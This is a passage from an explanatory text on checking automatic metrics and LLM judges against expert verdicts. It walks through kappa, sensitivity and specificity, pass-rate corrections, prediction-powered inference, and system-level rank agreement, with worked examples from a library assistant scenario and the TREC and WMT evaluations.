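| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Only the experts pass | 5 | 5 |
| Only the metric passes | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |

The metric agrees with the experts on 90 of each assistant's 100 answers. It catches 45 of the 50 answers that the experts reject from the second assistant, but only 5 of the 10 they reject from the first. A library that used it to hold back the first assistant's incomplete answers would still send out half of them. The metric's 90% agreement on the first assistant's answers is also no higher than that of a rule that passes every answer.

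*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a panel of language models that checked sentence pairs from BLiMP, an English grammar benchmark. Each pair should contain one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one, but a few pairs are faulty. The panel agreed with human judges on about 95% of the pairs but found only 11% of the faulty ones. Faults were so rare that flagging nothing would have produced about the same agreement. A single person agreed with the other judges less often, on 87% of pairs, but found 47% of the faulty ones.

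### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Overall agreement combines two rates, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of the answers passed by the experts that the metric also passes. Specificity is the share of the answers failed by the experts that the metric also fails. *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* points out that the choice of which verdict to call "positive" is arbitrary. Someone who treats a faulty answer as the positive case, as doctors do with a disease, will swap the two names.

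Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the first assistant, the experts and the metric each pass 90% of answers. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. For the second assistant, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

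| Measure | Question it answers | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often do the metric and the experts give the same verdict? | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | How many of the good answers does the metric pass? | 94% | 90% |
| Specificity | How many of the bad answers does the metric catch? | 50% | 90% |
| Kappa | How far does agreement exceed chance, where 1 is perfect? | 0.44 | 0.80 |

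Kappa shows when agreement is no better than chance. The textbook chapter *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes two observers who agree on 68% of subjects even though their ratings are independent, so their kappa is 0. A rule that passes every answer without reading it also has a kappa of 0.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict dominates, which many researchers find odd. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, but 52 of those were "yes" and one was "no", so kappa was 0.18. Rearranging the agreements as 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls this a paradox and finds that it becomes evident once the more common verdict exceeds about 60%. It recommends another statistic, AC1, which estimates chance agreement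 differently and stays close to the observed agreement.

For the library, AC1 would be a bad replacement for kappa. It is 0.88 for the first assistant and 0.80 for the second, so it is higher for the assistant where the metric misses half the bad answers. Kappa is low for that assistant, which is a more useful warning.

The critics are right, though, that comparing kappa between sets can mislead. A metric with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are good, but 0.59 when 90% of them are. Kappa can therefore fall after a developer improves the assistant, even if the metric is no worse.

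*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing LLM judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, or by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The two always rank judges in the same order, and neither changes with the share of good answers if the error rates stay the same. J is 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often and 1 for a perfect judge. J gives both error rates equal weight, so a library that considers it worse to pass a bad answer, because someone may make a wasted trip, should look at the two rates separately and give specificity more weight.

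### Correlation and agreement

When the metric gives grades, people usually report its correlation with the experts' grades. Correlation shows whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, but the numbers can still be far apart. Suppose the experts grade five answers 55, 62, 68, 75 and 90, and the metric always gives ten points more. The correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 70, the experts pass two answers and the metric passes four.

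A metric that puts answers in the right order but grades them too high or too low can still be used to find the twenty worst answers. Comparing its grades with a fixed pass mark, or publishing its pass rate, gives a wrong result.

Medical researchers used to make the same mistake when comparing instruments. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 of Bland's colleagues and relatives had a correlation of 0.94 between the two meters. Yet the meters could differ by up to 80 litres a minute for the same person, which would be unacceptable in a clinic.

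They recommended plotting the difference between the two readings against their average, with one point for each person. Applied to the library's grades, the method has four steps:

1. Decide how large a difference would be harmless, before looking at the data.
2. For each answer, plot the metric's grade minus the expert's grade against the average of the two.
3. Calculate the mean difference, which is the bias, and the standard deviation of the differences.
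4. Calculate the limits of agreement, which are the bias plus and minus two standard deviations. About 95% of differences should fall between them if the differences follow a normal distribution.

For the two meters, the bias was −2.1 litres a minute and the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8, so the limits of agreement were about −80 and +76. Their average readings were almost the same, but their readings for the same person often differed widely.

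The library's metric could have the reverse problem. If it is ten points too high on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 3, the limits are 4 and 16. Subtracting ten from every grade moves them to −6 and 6, which may be good enough. With a standard deviation of 15, the same subtraction leaves limits of −30 and 30, and the metric can't stand in for an expert on any single answer. (Some of that spread may come from the experts' own inconsistency.)

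The plot can also show a bias that changes with quality. If a judge scores weak answers 15 points too high and excellent ones 15 points too low, the mean difference may be zero, but the plotted points will slope downwards from left to right.

Correlation, like reliability, depends on how varied the answers are. Bland and Altman found a correlation of 0.94 across everyone they measured, but only 0.88 among people with readings below 500 and 0.90 among those above, although the meters were the same. An evaluator can likewise raise a metric's correlation by adding some very bad answers to the test set. A statistically significant correlation is also little evidence of agreement, since two methods designed to measure the same thing are almost certain to be related.

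### How many labelled answers are enough

A percentage from a random sample has a 95% margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the proportion and n is the number of answers behind it. If the library labels 200 answers and finds 90% agreement, the margin is about 4 points. But if the experts rejected only 20 of those answers, the specificity rests on 20 cases. A specificity of 50% then has a margin of about 22 points, so the metric might catch anything from 28% to 72% of bad answers.

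The library would need 96 rejected answers to bring that margin down to 10 points. If the experts reject one answer in ten, the library would have to label about 960 answers chosen at random. A better assistant would have fewer answers rejected, so the library would need more labels to test whether its metric can detect bad ones.

The grammar study had this difficulty too. One comparison between its best language-model checker and a panel of three people had only 19 faulty pairs. The checker's F1 (the F-measure at β = 1) was 0.077 lower than the panel's, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.304 to 0.150.

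To estimate specificity, the library has to label answers that the metric passed as well as ones that it failed. If it labelled only failed answers, every bad answer in the sample would be one that the metric had caught, so the estimate would be 100%. To find more bad answers, the library can label a larger share of the failed answers than of the passed ones, but then it has to weight each label to correct for the uneven selection.

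*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with a small pilot, for example ten answers that people consider correct and ten that they consider incorrect. The judge's error rates in the pilot show which kind of answer contributes more uncertainty and should get more of the remaining labels. This works if the evaluator already has answers that experts have accepted and rejected, for example from an earlier test.

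### The corrected pass rate

If we know how often a metric makes each kind of mistake, we can correct its pass rate. Let θ be the share of answers that the experts would pass. The metric passes some of these correctly and also passes some of the bad answers:

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ and solving for it gives

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

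Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which warned that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it.

Suppose the metric passes 70% of an assistant's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.55 = 54.5%. At that rate, about 545 of 1,000 answers are good. The metric passes about 518 of those and 182 of the 455 bad ones, which adds up to the 700 it passed.

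A raw pass rate can be wrong in either direction. Lee and colleagues show that it is too high when the true rate is below

(1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low when the true rate is above it. In the library's case the turning point is 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 89%, so the metric flatters every assistant except a very good one. It also makes assistants look more alike than they are. The denominator of the correction is Youden's J, here 0.55, and a true difference of 10 points between two assistants appears as a difference of 5.5.

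The target needs adjusting as well. If the library tolerates 20% bad answers, the metric will fail 60% of those and, by mistake, 5% of the other 80%. That comes to 16% of all answers, so the adjusted target is 16%. An assistant with a measured failure rate of 18% would seem to meet the original 20% target, although nearly 24% of its answers are bad. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled set to estimate the judge's error rates and adjusts the threshold this way as the first step in a statistical test.

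The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the error rates are estimates. The approximate variance that Lee and colleagues use has three parts:

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec) ÷ m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled answers that the experts failed and passed. If the metric grades 1,000 answers and experts label another 200, the corrected 54.5% has a margin of about 11 points. The raw 70% has a margin of only 3 points, but its whole interval is too high.

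The library could also ignore the metric and use the experts' pass rate alone. If those 200 labelled answers are a random sample of the same assistant's output, that rate has a margin of 7 points, compared with 11 for the corrected score. The correction is therefore a poor use of labels from the answers under test. Its advantage is that the library can reuse labels from elsewhere, such as last year's answers, as long as the metric's error rates are the same for both sets.

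### When the error rates differ between systems

Reusing one set of labels for several systems saves labelling work, but it assumes that the metric has the same sensitivity and specificity for each system. A difference in writing style can break that assumption. Suppose two assistants both give 54.5% good answers, but the second writes so confidently that the metric's specificity on its answers is 0.50 instead of 0.60. Its observed pass rate is 74.5%, against 70% for the first. If the library corrects both with the first assistant's error rates, the second appears to give 62.8% good answers. The correction therefore increases the second assistant's false lead from 4.5 points to more than 8.

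Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a mismatch of this kind grows in proportion to 1/J, so it is largest for weak judges. In his simulations with a J of 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave estimates further from the true difference than no correction did, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

Fiedler found the same problem in real data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, each judge was about equally good on both models' answers. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. For biology, the shared correction could rank the wrong model first with high apparent confidence.

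Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for every system and reporting the difference with its interval. If the interval excludes zero, the systems shouldn't share a correction. If it includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The check needs expert labels for each system, so sharing a correction saves less labelling than it would without the check.

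### Prediction-powered inference

If the library already has labels for each assistant, it can make better use of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements. To estimate a pass rate this way, the library would take the metric's average over all the answers, add the experts' average on a labelled sample, and subtract the metric's average on that same sample.

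Suppose the metric passes 70% of 1,000 answers, and the librarians label another 200 chosen at random from the same assistant's output.

| Verdicts on the labelled answers | Number | Expert verdict minus metric verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 114 | 0 |
| Only the experts pass | 2 | +1 |
| Only the metric passes | 26 | −1 |
| Both fail | 58 | 0 |

The average difference is (2 − 26) ÷ 200 = −0.12, so the estimated pass rate is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58. The method works equally well for grades, where each difference can be any number of points.

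The margin of error depends on how much the differences vary:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ n + variance of the metric's scores ÷ N)

where n is the number of labelled answers and N the number that only the metric has scored. In this example the margin is slightly under 6 points, while the 200 expert verdicts alone would give 7. If the metric had wrongly passed 36 answers and wrongly failed 12, the average difference would still be −0.12, but the margin would be slightly wider than with the expert verdicts alone.

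A later version, PPI++, prevents this by giving the metric less weight when it predicts the expert labels poorly. With the best weight, the variance is never larger than that of the expert labels alone. For the assistant with the corrected rate of 54.5%, PPI++ gives a margin of about 6 points, compared with 11 for the Rogan–Gladen correction on the same data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive general conditions under which prediction-powered estimates have the smaller variance in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

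Survey statisticians have long used the same basic formula, which they call the difference estimator. It requires no assumption about how good the metric is. But in the basic version, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source, and that the metric was not built from the labels now used to correct it. If it had been, the differences would look smaller than they really are.

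Lee and colleagues consider the first of these assumptions a weakness. Suppose the library labels answers from a month when half were good, and the metric has the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.60 used earlier. The average difference, label minus metric, is −0.175. A month later, 80% of answers are good and the metric passes 84%. Adding the old difference to the new pass rate gives an estimate of 66.5%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula correctly gives 80%, because the metric's error rates have not changed.

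Prediction-powered inference is usually a safer choice than Rogan–Gladen when new labels are affordable. It goes wrong if the labelled sample doesn't represent the answers under test, but an evaluator can prevent this by drawing a fresh random sample. Rogan–Gladen goes wrong when the metric's error rates change, which an evaluator can't prevent.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

A metric that closely tracks the experts reduces the number of labels needed, but there is a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure the saving by a factor that compares the variance with and without the judge. A factor of 2 means that 100 expert labels with the judge's help are worth 200 without it. For pass/fail verdicts and random sampling, they prove that no unbiased method can exceed

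factor = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Even an unlimited supply of judge verdicts can't raise the factor above this value.

They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the expert labels. The reason is easiest to see with a very good system, such as one that fails on 5% of questions. If the judge is wrong on 5% of answers, half of its alarms will be false even if it catches every failure.

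Only the first of the library's two assistants meets this condition. It succeeds 90% of the time and the metric agrees with the experts 90% of the time, so the limit of 2 applies. The actual correlation is 0.44, which gives a factor of only 1.25. The second assistant succeeds 50% of the time, so the limit doesn't apply, and a correlation of 0.80 gives a factor of 2.8. The metric therefore saves more work on the second assistant, which the library is less likely to buy.

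Dorner and colleagues also calculated the factor for real judges on MMLU, an older set of exam questions, and on MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 chose between chatbot replies. With pass/fail verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. These models are old, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

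The limit is higher for tasks on which judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes only one-fifth as many mistakes as the evaluated system, the limit rises from 2 to 10. The library's task may well be of this kind, because a judge given the list of four facts only needs to check whether an answer contains them. Without the list, the judge would have to be as accurate about the renewal rules as the assistant is.

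Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan a study. The evaluator first calculates how many expert ratings would be enough without a judge. If that number is 200 and a pilot study gives a ρ² of 0.70, 65 expert ratings are enough when the judge rates 2,000 answers. However many answers the judge rates, the study still needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 expert ratings. For a judge within Dorner and colleagues' limit, the minimum would be at least 100.

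Experts should also rate more answers where the judge predicts their ratings poorly. In Kim's example, there are two groups of 500 answers, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The plan with the fewest expert ratings uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. In the cases Kim compared, an uneven split like this needed at most 12.9% fewer ratings than an even one, so an even split is reasonable if the evaluator doesn't know in advance where the judge is weak.

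### Reporting results from an LLM judge

Researchers often check a judge against a few human ratings, report "substantial agreement", discard the ratings and run their statistics on the judge's scores. Kim objects to discarding the experts' ratings because they are what the study set out to measure. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that the practice can also produce false discoveries.

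In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, the researchers take many sensible precautions, such as combining several judges, keeping separate data for validation and having two people rate a random subset. The judge reaches substantial agreement, yet a test on its raw scores shows a highly significant difference that doesn't exist. In simulations with numerical grades, the risk of such a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect" on many of the usual measures. This is probably because a precise judge's scores vary little, so even a small bias towards one system can produce a statistically significant difference.

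Arawjo addresses this by applying prediction-powered corrections to the tests themselves, using his free program, evalstats. The program needs at least 15 human labels to report any statistics. As a rule of thumb, he considers a judge worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The metric for the library's first assistant agrees with the experts on 90% of answers, but its ρ² is just under 0.2.

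Lee and colleagues recommend giving every corrected score an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the test set. Fiedler also recommends reporting J for each system, with its own interval. Readers can calculate most of these figures from the four counts, which take little space to report. The library could write: "The judge passed 70% of 1,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 more answers from the same assistant, the judge and the librarians both passed 114 and both failed 58. The judge alone passed 26, and the librarians alone passed 2. The corrected pass rate is 58%, plus or minus 6 points."

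## Agreement on which system is better

System-level agreement is how closely a metric and experts agree on the ranking of systems, after averaging over many outputs. A metric that scores many individual answers wrongly can still identify the better of two assistants, because some of its errors cancel out over a few hundred questions.

### Kendall's tau

The usual measure of system-level agreement is Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

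τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose the librarians rank four assistants P, Q, R, S from best to worst, and the metric ranks them P, R, Q, S. Four assistants form six pairs. The rankings agree on five and differ on one, so τ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. If there are no ties,

share of pairs in the same order = (τ + 1) ÷ 2

which here is 83%. A τ of 0.5 sounds respectable but means that one pair in four is the wrong way round. According to Lin and Demner-Fushman, in *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), researchers usually consider a τ above 0.8 good and aim for 0.9, which means one reversed pair in twenty. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, point out that going from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the number of reversed pairs.

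### From matching words to matching facts

NIST's assessors wrote each list of nuggets only once but had to check every system's answers against it by hand. In 2005 Lin and Demner-Fushman automated the checking with a program called POURPRE. For each nugget, it finds the fragment of the answer that shares the most words with the nugget and gives credit equal to the fraction of the nugget's words found there. With the nugget "bring photo ID", "bring your ID" would earn 2/3, and "a passport or driving licence" would earn nothing. These credits replace the assessor's yes-or-no marks in the F-score.

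POURPRE's rankings correlated with the official ones at τ = 0.878 for the 54 runs of 2003, 0.833 for the 63 runs of 2004 and 0.709 for the 72 runs of 2005. These correlations are high for a program that can't match paraphrases. It did well because almost all systems of the time copied passages from documents, so their wording often matched the nuggets.

In one 2005 run, a trained librarian supplied the answers, which mostly summarised the documents instead of copying them. The assessors gave this run the highest score, but POURPRE scored it poorly. This failure has little effect on τ, which rises only from 0.709 to 0.731 when the run is left out.

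Language models can recognise paraphrases and can also write the list of nuggets. In the automatic system that Pradeep and colleagues tested at TREC 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the relevant documents and lists up to 30 facts. It labels each fact vital or okay, keeps the 20 most important, and marks every answer against them. The researchers compared the resulting vital recall with NIST's own marking of 45 runs on 56 topics (TREC's term for queries). NIST's assessors had edited a model's draft list for 36 topics and written their own for the other 20, and they marked the answers without seeing the model's marks.

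| What the rankings cover | What the model did | Assessors' nuggets | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole systems | Listed and marked | Edited, 36 topics | 0.887 | 94% |
| Whole systems | Listed and marked | Edited, 20 of those topics | 0.826 | 91% |
| Whole systems | Listed and marked | Written from scratch, 20 topics | 0.727 | 86% |
| Answers to one topic, averaged over topics | Listed and marked | Edited, 36 topics | 0.490 | 75% |
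| Answers to one topic, averaged over topics | Marked only | Edited, 36 topics | 0.662 | 83% |

(The percentages for single topics are rough, because many answers to the same query tie.)

The 45 runs form 990 pairs. The automatic ranking reverses about 56 of them when the assessors edited the nuggets and about 135 when they wrote their own. Part of the drop in agreement comes from having fewer topics, as the second row shows. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that assessors who edit a draft may also stay close to it. If so, 0.887 overstates the agreement, because the standard contains some of the model's own output. The 0.727 figure is a fairer test of full automation, though it is less certain because it is based on 20 topics.

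Agreement within a topic is much lower. It improves considerably when GPT-4o marks answers against the assessors' list, so much of the disagreement must come from which facts are on the list. The improvement is even larger when Pradeep and colleagues rank all answers to all topics together, with τ rising from 0.328 to 0.599. If the list for one topic is too strict, every answer to that topic scores lower. This hardly affects the order within the topic, but it misleads anyone searching the whole collection for the worst answers. The library can avoid most of this problem by having its staff write the four facts and using a model only for the marking.

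Pradeep and colleagues consider their method a good substitute for manual scoring of whole systems but "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers".

The 2025 contest used longer queries of several sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared three degrees of automation with fully manual scores for 20 runs on 22 topics. For vital recall, agreement was weakest when models did everything, including choosing the relevant documents. It was stronger when assessors chose the documents, and strongest when assessors also edited the nuggets and GPT-4.1 only marked the answers.

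For whole runs, however, the differences are small. In the published scores, which have two decimals, the three versions reverse 15, 19 and 14 of the 190 pairs. Human help therefore seems to be useful mostly for ranking the answers to a single topic.

### Why averages agree when single answers don't

The 2025 contest also shows how much agreement on individual labels can differ from agreement on the ranking of systems. Teams submitted automatic labels for each passage's relevance to a query, on a five-point scale. The best set matched the assessors' labels only 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. Yet when Upadhyay and colleagues scored 46 search runs with labels from a group of language models, the ranking was close to the one from the assessors' labels. On the main measure, the same two runs came first and the same four came last.

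Averaging reduces random errors. If a metric's recall for one answer is typically off by 0.3, as often too high as too low, its average over n answers is typically off by 0.3 ÷ √n, which is 0.07 for 20 topics and 0.04 for 56. If one assistant's true recall is 0.70 and another's is 0.60, and the errors are normally distributed, the metric ranks a single pair of answers with that difference correctly 59% of the time. Its averages over 56 topics rank the two assistants correctly 96% of the time.

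Errors that affect all systems equally cancel when systems are compared, but they remain in the absolute scores. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, marking 27% of nuggets as fully supported on the same edited lists where they marked 36%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient and gave all 20 runs a higher vital recall than the assessors had, with an average of 0.34 instead of 0.25. Most pairs of runs stayed in the same order whether the model or the assessors did the marking. But with a pass mark of 0.34, two of the 2025 runs would pass on the assessors' marks and ten on the model's.

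But the increase varied between runs, from 0.03 to 0.16. One run that ranked ninth on the assessors' marks fell to fourteenth because its score rose by only 0.04.

Errors that favour one kind of system don't shrink as questions are added or cancel out when two systems are compared. Suppose the library's second assistant is really 0.05 worse than the first, but an LLM judge gives it an extra 0.08 for its confident style, so it appears 0.03 better. With the same random error as before, the judge scores the worse assistant higher 70% of the time on a test of 56 questions and 99% of the time on a test of 1,000.

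### What distorts the figure

System-level agreement depends on both the metric and the systems compared. Including very weak systems inflates it, because almost any metric scores them below the rest. The table shows invented average scores for six assistants.

| Assistant | Experts | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| D | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.74 |
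| F | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The metric ranks E first, although the experts consider it the worst of the five serious candidates. Among those five, the ordinary correlation is 0 and τ is 0.2. Adding F raises the correlation to 0.996 and τ to 0.47, but the metric is no more useful for choosing between A and E.

Mathur and colleagues showed in 2020 that correlations between translation metrics and human scores depend heavily on such outliers, as *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts. *TQLite* (2026), a study of automatic translation scoring, omits correlations for this reason and because they are unreliable in small samples. Kendall's τ is more robust because it doesn't depend on how far F is from the others, but F still adds five easy pairs.

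The 2025 contest also had easy pairs. When GPT-4.1 marked answers against the edited nuggets, it reversed 4 of the 15 pairs among the assessors' top six runs, but only 10 of the other 175. Someone who wants to buy one of the best systems therefore faces an error rate of 27%, compared with 7% overall. Evaluators should also calculate τ using only the systems they would seriously consider.

τ is unreliable when there are few systems. Five assistants form only ten pairs, and a metric that ranked them at random would reach a τ of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. With two assistants, τ can only be 1 or −1.

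Ties complicate the calculation. If an answer can contain between zero and four vital facts, its recall has only five possible values, so many answers to the same question will tie. The simple formula counts a tied pair as neither right nor wrong but still includes it in the total, which pulls τ towards 0. Other versions of τ adjust the total, so two studies can report different figures for the same rankings. Ties also make the conversion from τ to a share of pairs inexact. It is clearer to report how many pairs are in the same order, how many are in reverse order, and how many are tied.

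Pairs of systems with close scores can make a metric look worse than it is, because experts may not be able to separate them either. POURPRE reversed 81 of the 1,431 pairs of runs in 2003, but the official scores in all 81 differed by 0.061 or less, well below Voorhees's threshold of 0.1. The metric therefore disagreed with the assessors only about pairs that couldn't be ordered reliably from the official scores. In 2005, by contrast, 23 of the reversed pairs differed by more than 0.1, and many of these involved the librarian's run.

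Lin and Demner-Fushman also measured how much the official ranking depended on one assessor's opinion of which nuggets were vital. They kept the assessors' matches but distributed the vital and okay labels at random. The new rankings had an average τ of 0.78 to 0.84 with the official ones, depending on the year, which is similar to POURPRE's τ. They concluded that further tuning of POURPRE might amount to "overtraining on the whims of a particular human assessor".

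### Soft pairwise accuracy

Researchers in machine translation often report pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as the experts. It counts a wrong order as a full error, even when the metric's scores are close and the experts could hardly separate the two systems. It can also easily give quite different metrics the same score, since ten systems, for example, form only 45 pairs.

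Thompson and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024 with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, they calculate a p-value from the experts' scores and another from the metric's. The p-value here shows how often chance alone would give the first system at least as large a lead as it had. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 means that the second is, and 0.5 means that there is nothing between them. Then

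soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of (1 − |experts' p − metric's p|)

| Situation | Experts' p | Metric's p | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are sure and agree | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Neither is sure, and they lean opposite ways | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Only the experts are sure | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Both are sure and disagree | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.03 |

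The third row matters as much as the second because ordinary pairwise accuracy gives full credit to a metric that happens to score the better system higher, even if it can barely detect the difference.

However, even a useless metric can get a high soft score. A metric that found no difference between any two systems would always have a p-value of 0.5, so it would score about 0.5 on pairs where the experts are sure which system is better and nearly 1 on pairs where they aren't. With equal numbers of each, it would average about 0.75, which is only 0.10 below a score of 0.85.

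### Results from the translation contests

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a contest for metrics and has used soft pairwise accuracy to rank them at system level since 2024. The contest also tests metrics on single segments of text, such as sentences or paragraphs.

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. Metrics based on large language models did best on whole systems, but YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, three older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference, led on single segments. Lavie and colleagues called this result surprising and could not fully explain it. Their segment measure gives credit for recognising ties, and it treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold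 fitted to each metric.

In 2026, language models led at both levels. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the contest's results for eight translation directions. The segment measure, new that year, correlates differences between the metric's scores for pairs of translations with differences between their human scores.

| Metric | How it works | Whole systems (soft pairwise accuracy) | Single segments (correlation of differences) |
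|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Counts short strings of characters shared with a reference | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| gemba-poly | LLM judge based on the older Llama 3.3 70B | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET22 | Smaller model trained on human ratings, with a reference | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | Compares a model's representations of words with a reference | 0.858 | 0.496 |
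| COMETKiwi22 | Like COMET22, without a reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Because the segment measure changed, we can't tell how much of the improvement since 2025 comes from better judges. Comparisons within 2026 are safer. chrF is only 0.034 behind the best judge on whole systems, even though it just counts characters and doesn't use the original text, but it is 0.135 behind on single segments. The two scales differ, so these gaps are only roughly comparable. A metric's rank at one level is also a poor guide to its rank at the other. COMET22 beats chrF on segments but loses to it on whole systems, while gemba-poly almost matches chrF on systems but is far behind it on segments.

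People also find single segments hard to judge. Tencent's team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. English translation experts then revised the scores, and the average of the revised scores served as the standard. For pairs of translations of the same text, the annotators agreed with the standard on which was better 54.7% of the time on average. TransRubric, the team's own LLM judge, agreed with it 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators did, even though the standard was built from the annotators' scores. An LLM judge can therefore do as well as a typical professional at this task and still get about four pairs in ten wrong.

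### Checking the metric at the level of use

Evaluators should validate a metric at the level where people will use it, because a metric can agree closely with experts on single answers and still rank the worse system higher.

Suppose the librarians pass 80 of 100 answers from one assistant and 78 of 100 from another. The metric matches the librarians on every answer from the first assistant. On the second, it passes five answers they failed and matches them on the rest. It agrees with the librarians on 195 of 200 answers, or 97.5%, but ranks the second assistant first, with 83 passes to 80.

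To choose an assistant, the library should have both its staff and the metric score the actual candidates' answers to the same questions. With only two or three candidates, τ is nearly useless, so the library should compare one assistant's lead over another on the librarians' scores with its lead on the metric, each with a margin of error. If the metric shows a lead of 0.10 and the librarians' scores show a lead of 0.02, the order is right, but a library relying on the metric could pay far too much for the better assistant.

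Debugging requires agreement within a question. A developer needs to know which fact an answer left out, so the check should be whether the facts the metric marks as missing really are missing. Debugging also involves comparing versions of the same assistant, which usually differ much less than rival products. If a new version improves true recall by 0.02 and the metric's random error is 0.3 per answer, the developer needs about 1,800 questions for the improvement to be twice the random error of the comparison. Two versions of one assistant often make similar mistakes, and if the metric's errors on them are also similar, the developer needs fewer questions.

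To use the metric to accept or reject a single answer, the library needs to know the metric's sensitivity and specificity on answers like the ones it will send out, and it can't get these from a ranking of systems.

A metric must also rank systems by the right criterion. Dietz and colleagues tested an automatic judge on 59 runs from another 2025 contest, in which systems wrote reports with citations. The judge's ranking had a τ of 0.70 with the official ranking for how many of the needed facts each report covered, but −0.01 with the official ranking for whether the citations supported the text.

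## What a disagreement between metric and experts shows

In the library's random sample of 200 answers, the LLM judge and the librarians gave different verdicts on 28. The judge alone passed 26 of these, and the librarians alone passed two. It would be natural to call the judge unfit. But the librarians may have made mistakes, or they may have understood "complete" differently from the person who wrote the judge's instructions. The conclusion follows only if four premises are true:

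1. The experts applied the stated criterion.
2. They judged the same outputs as the metric, with enough information to judge them.
3. They are consistent enough for their verdicts to serve as a standard.
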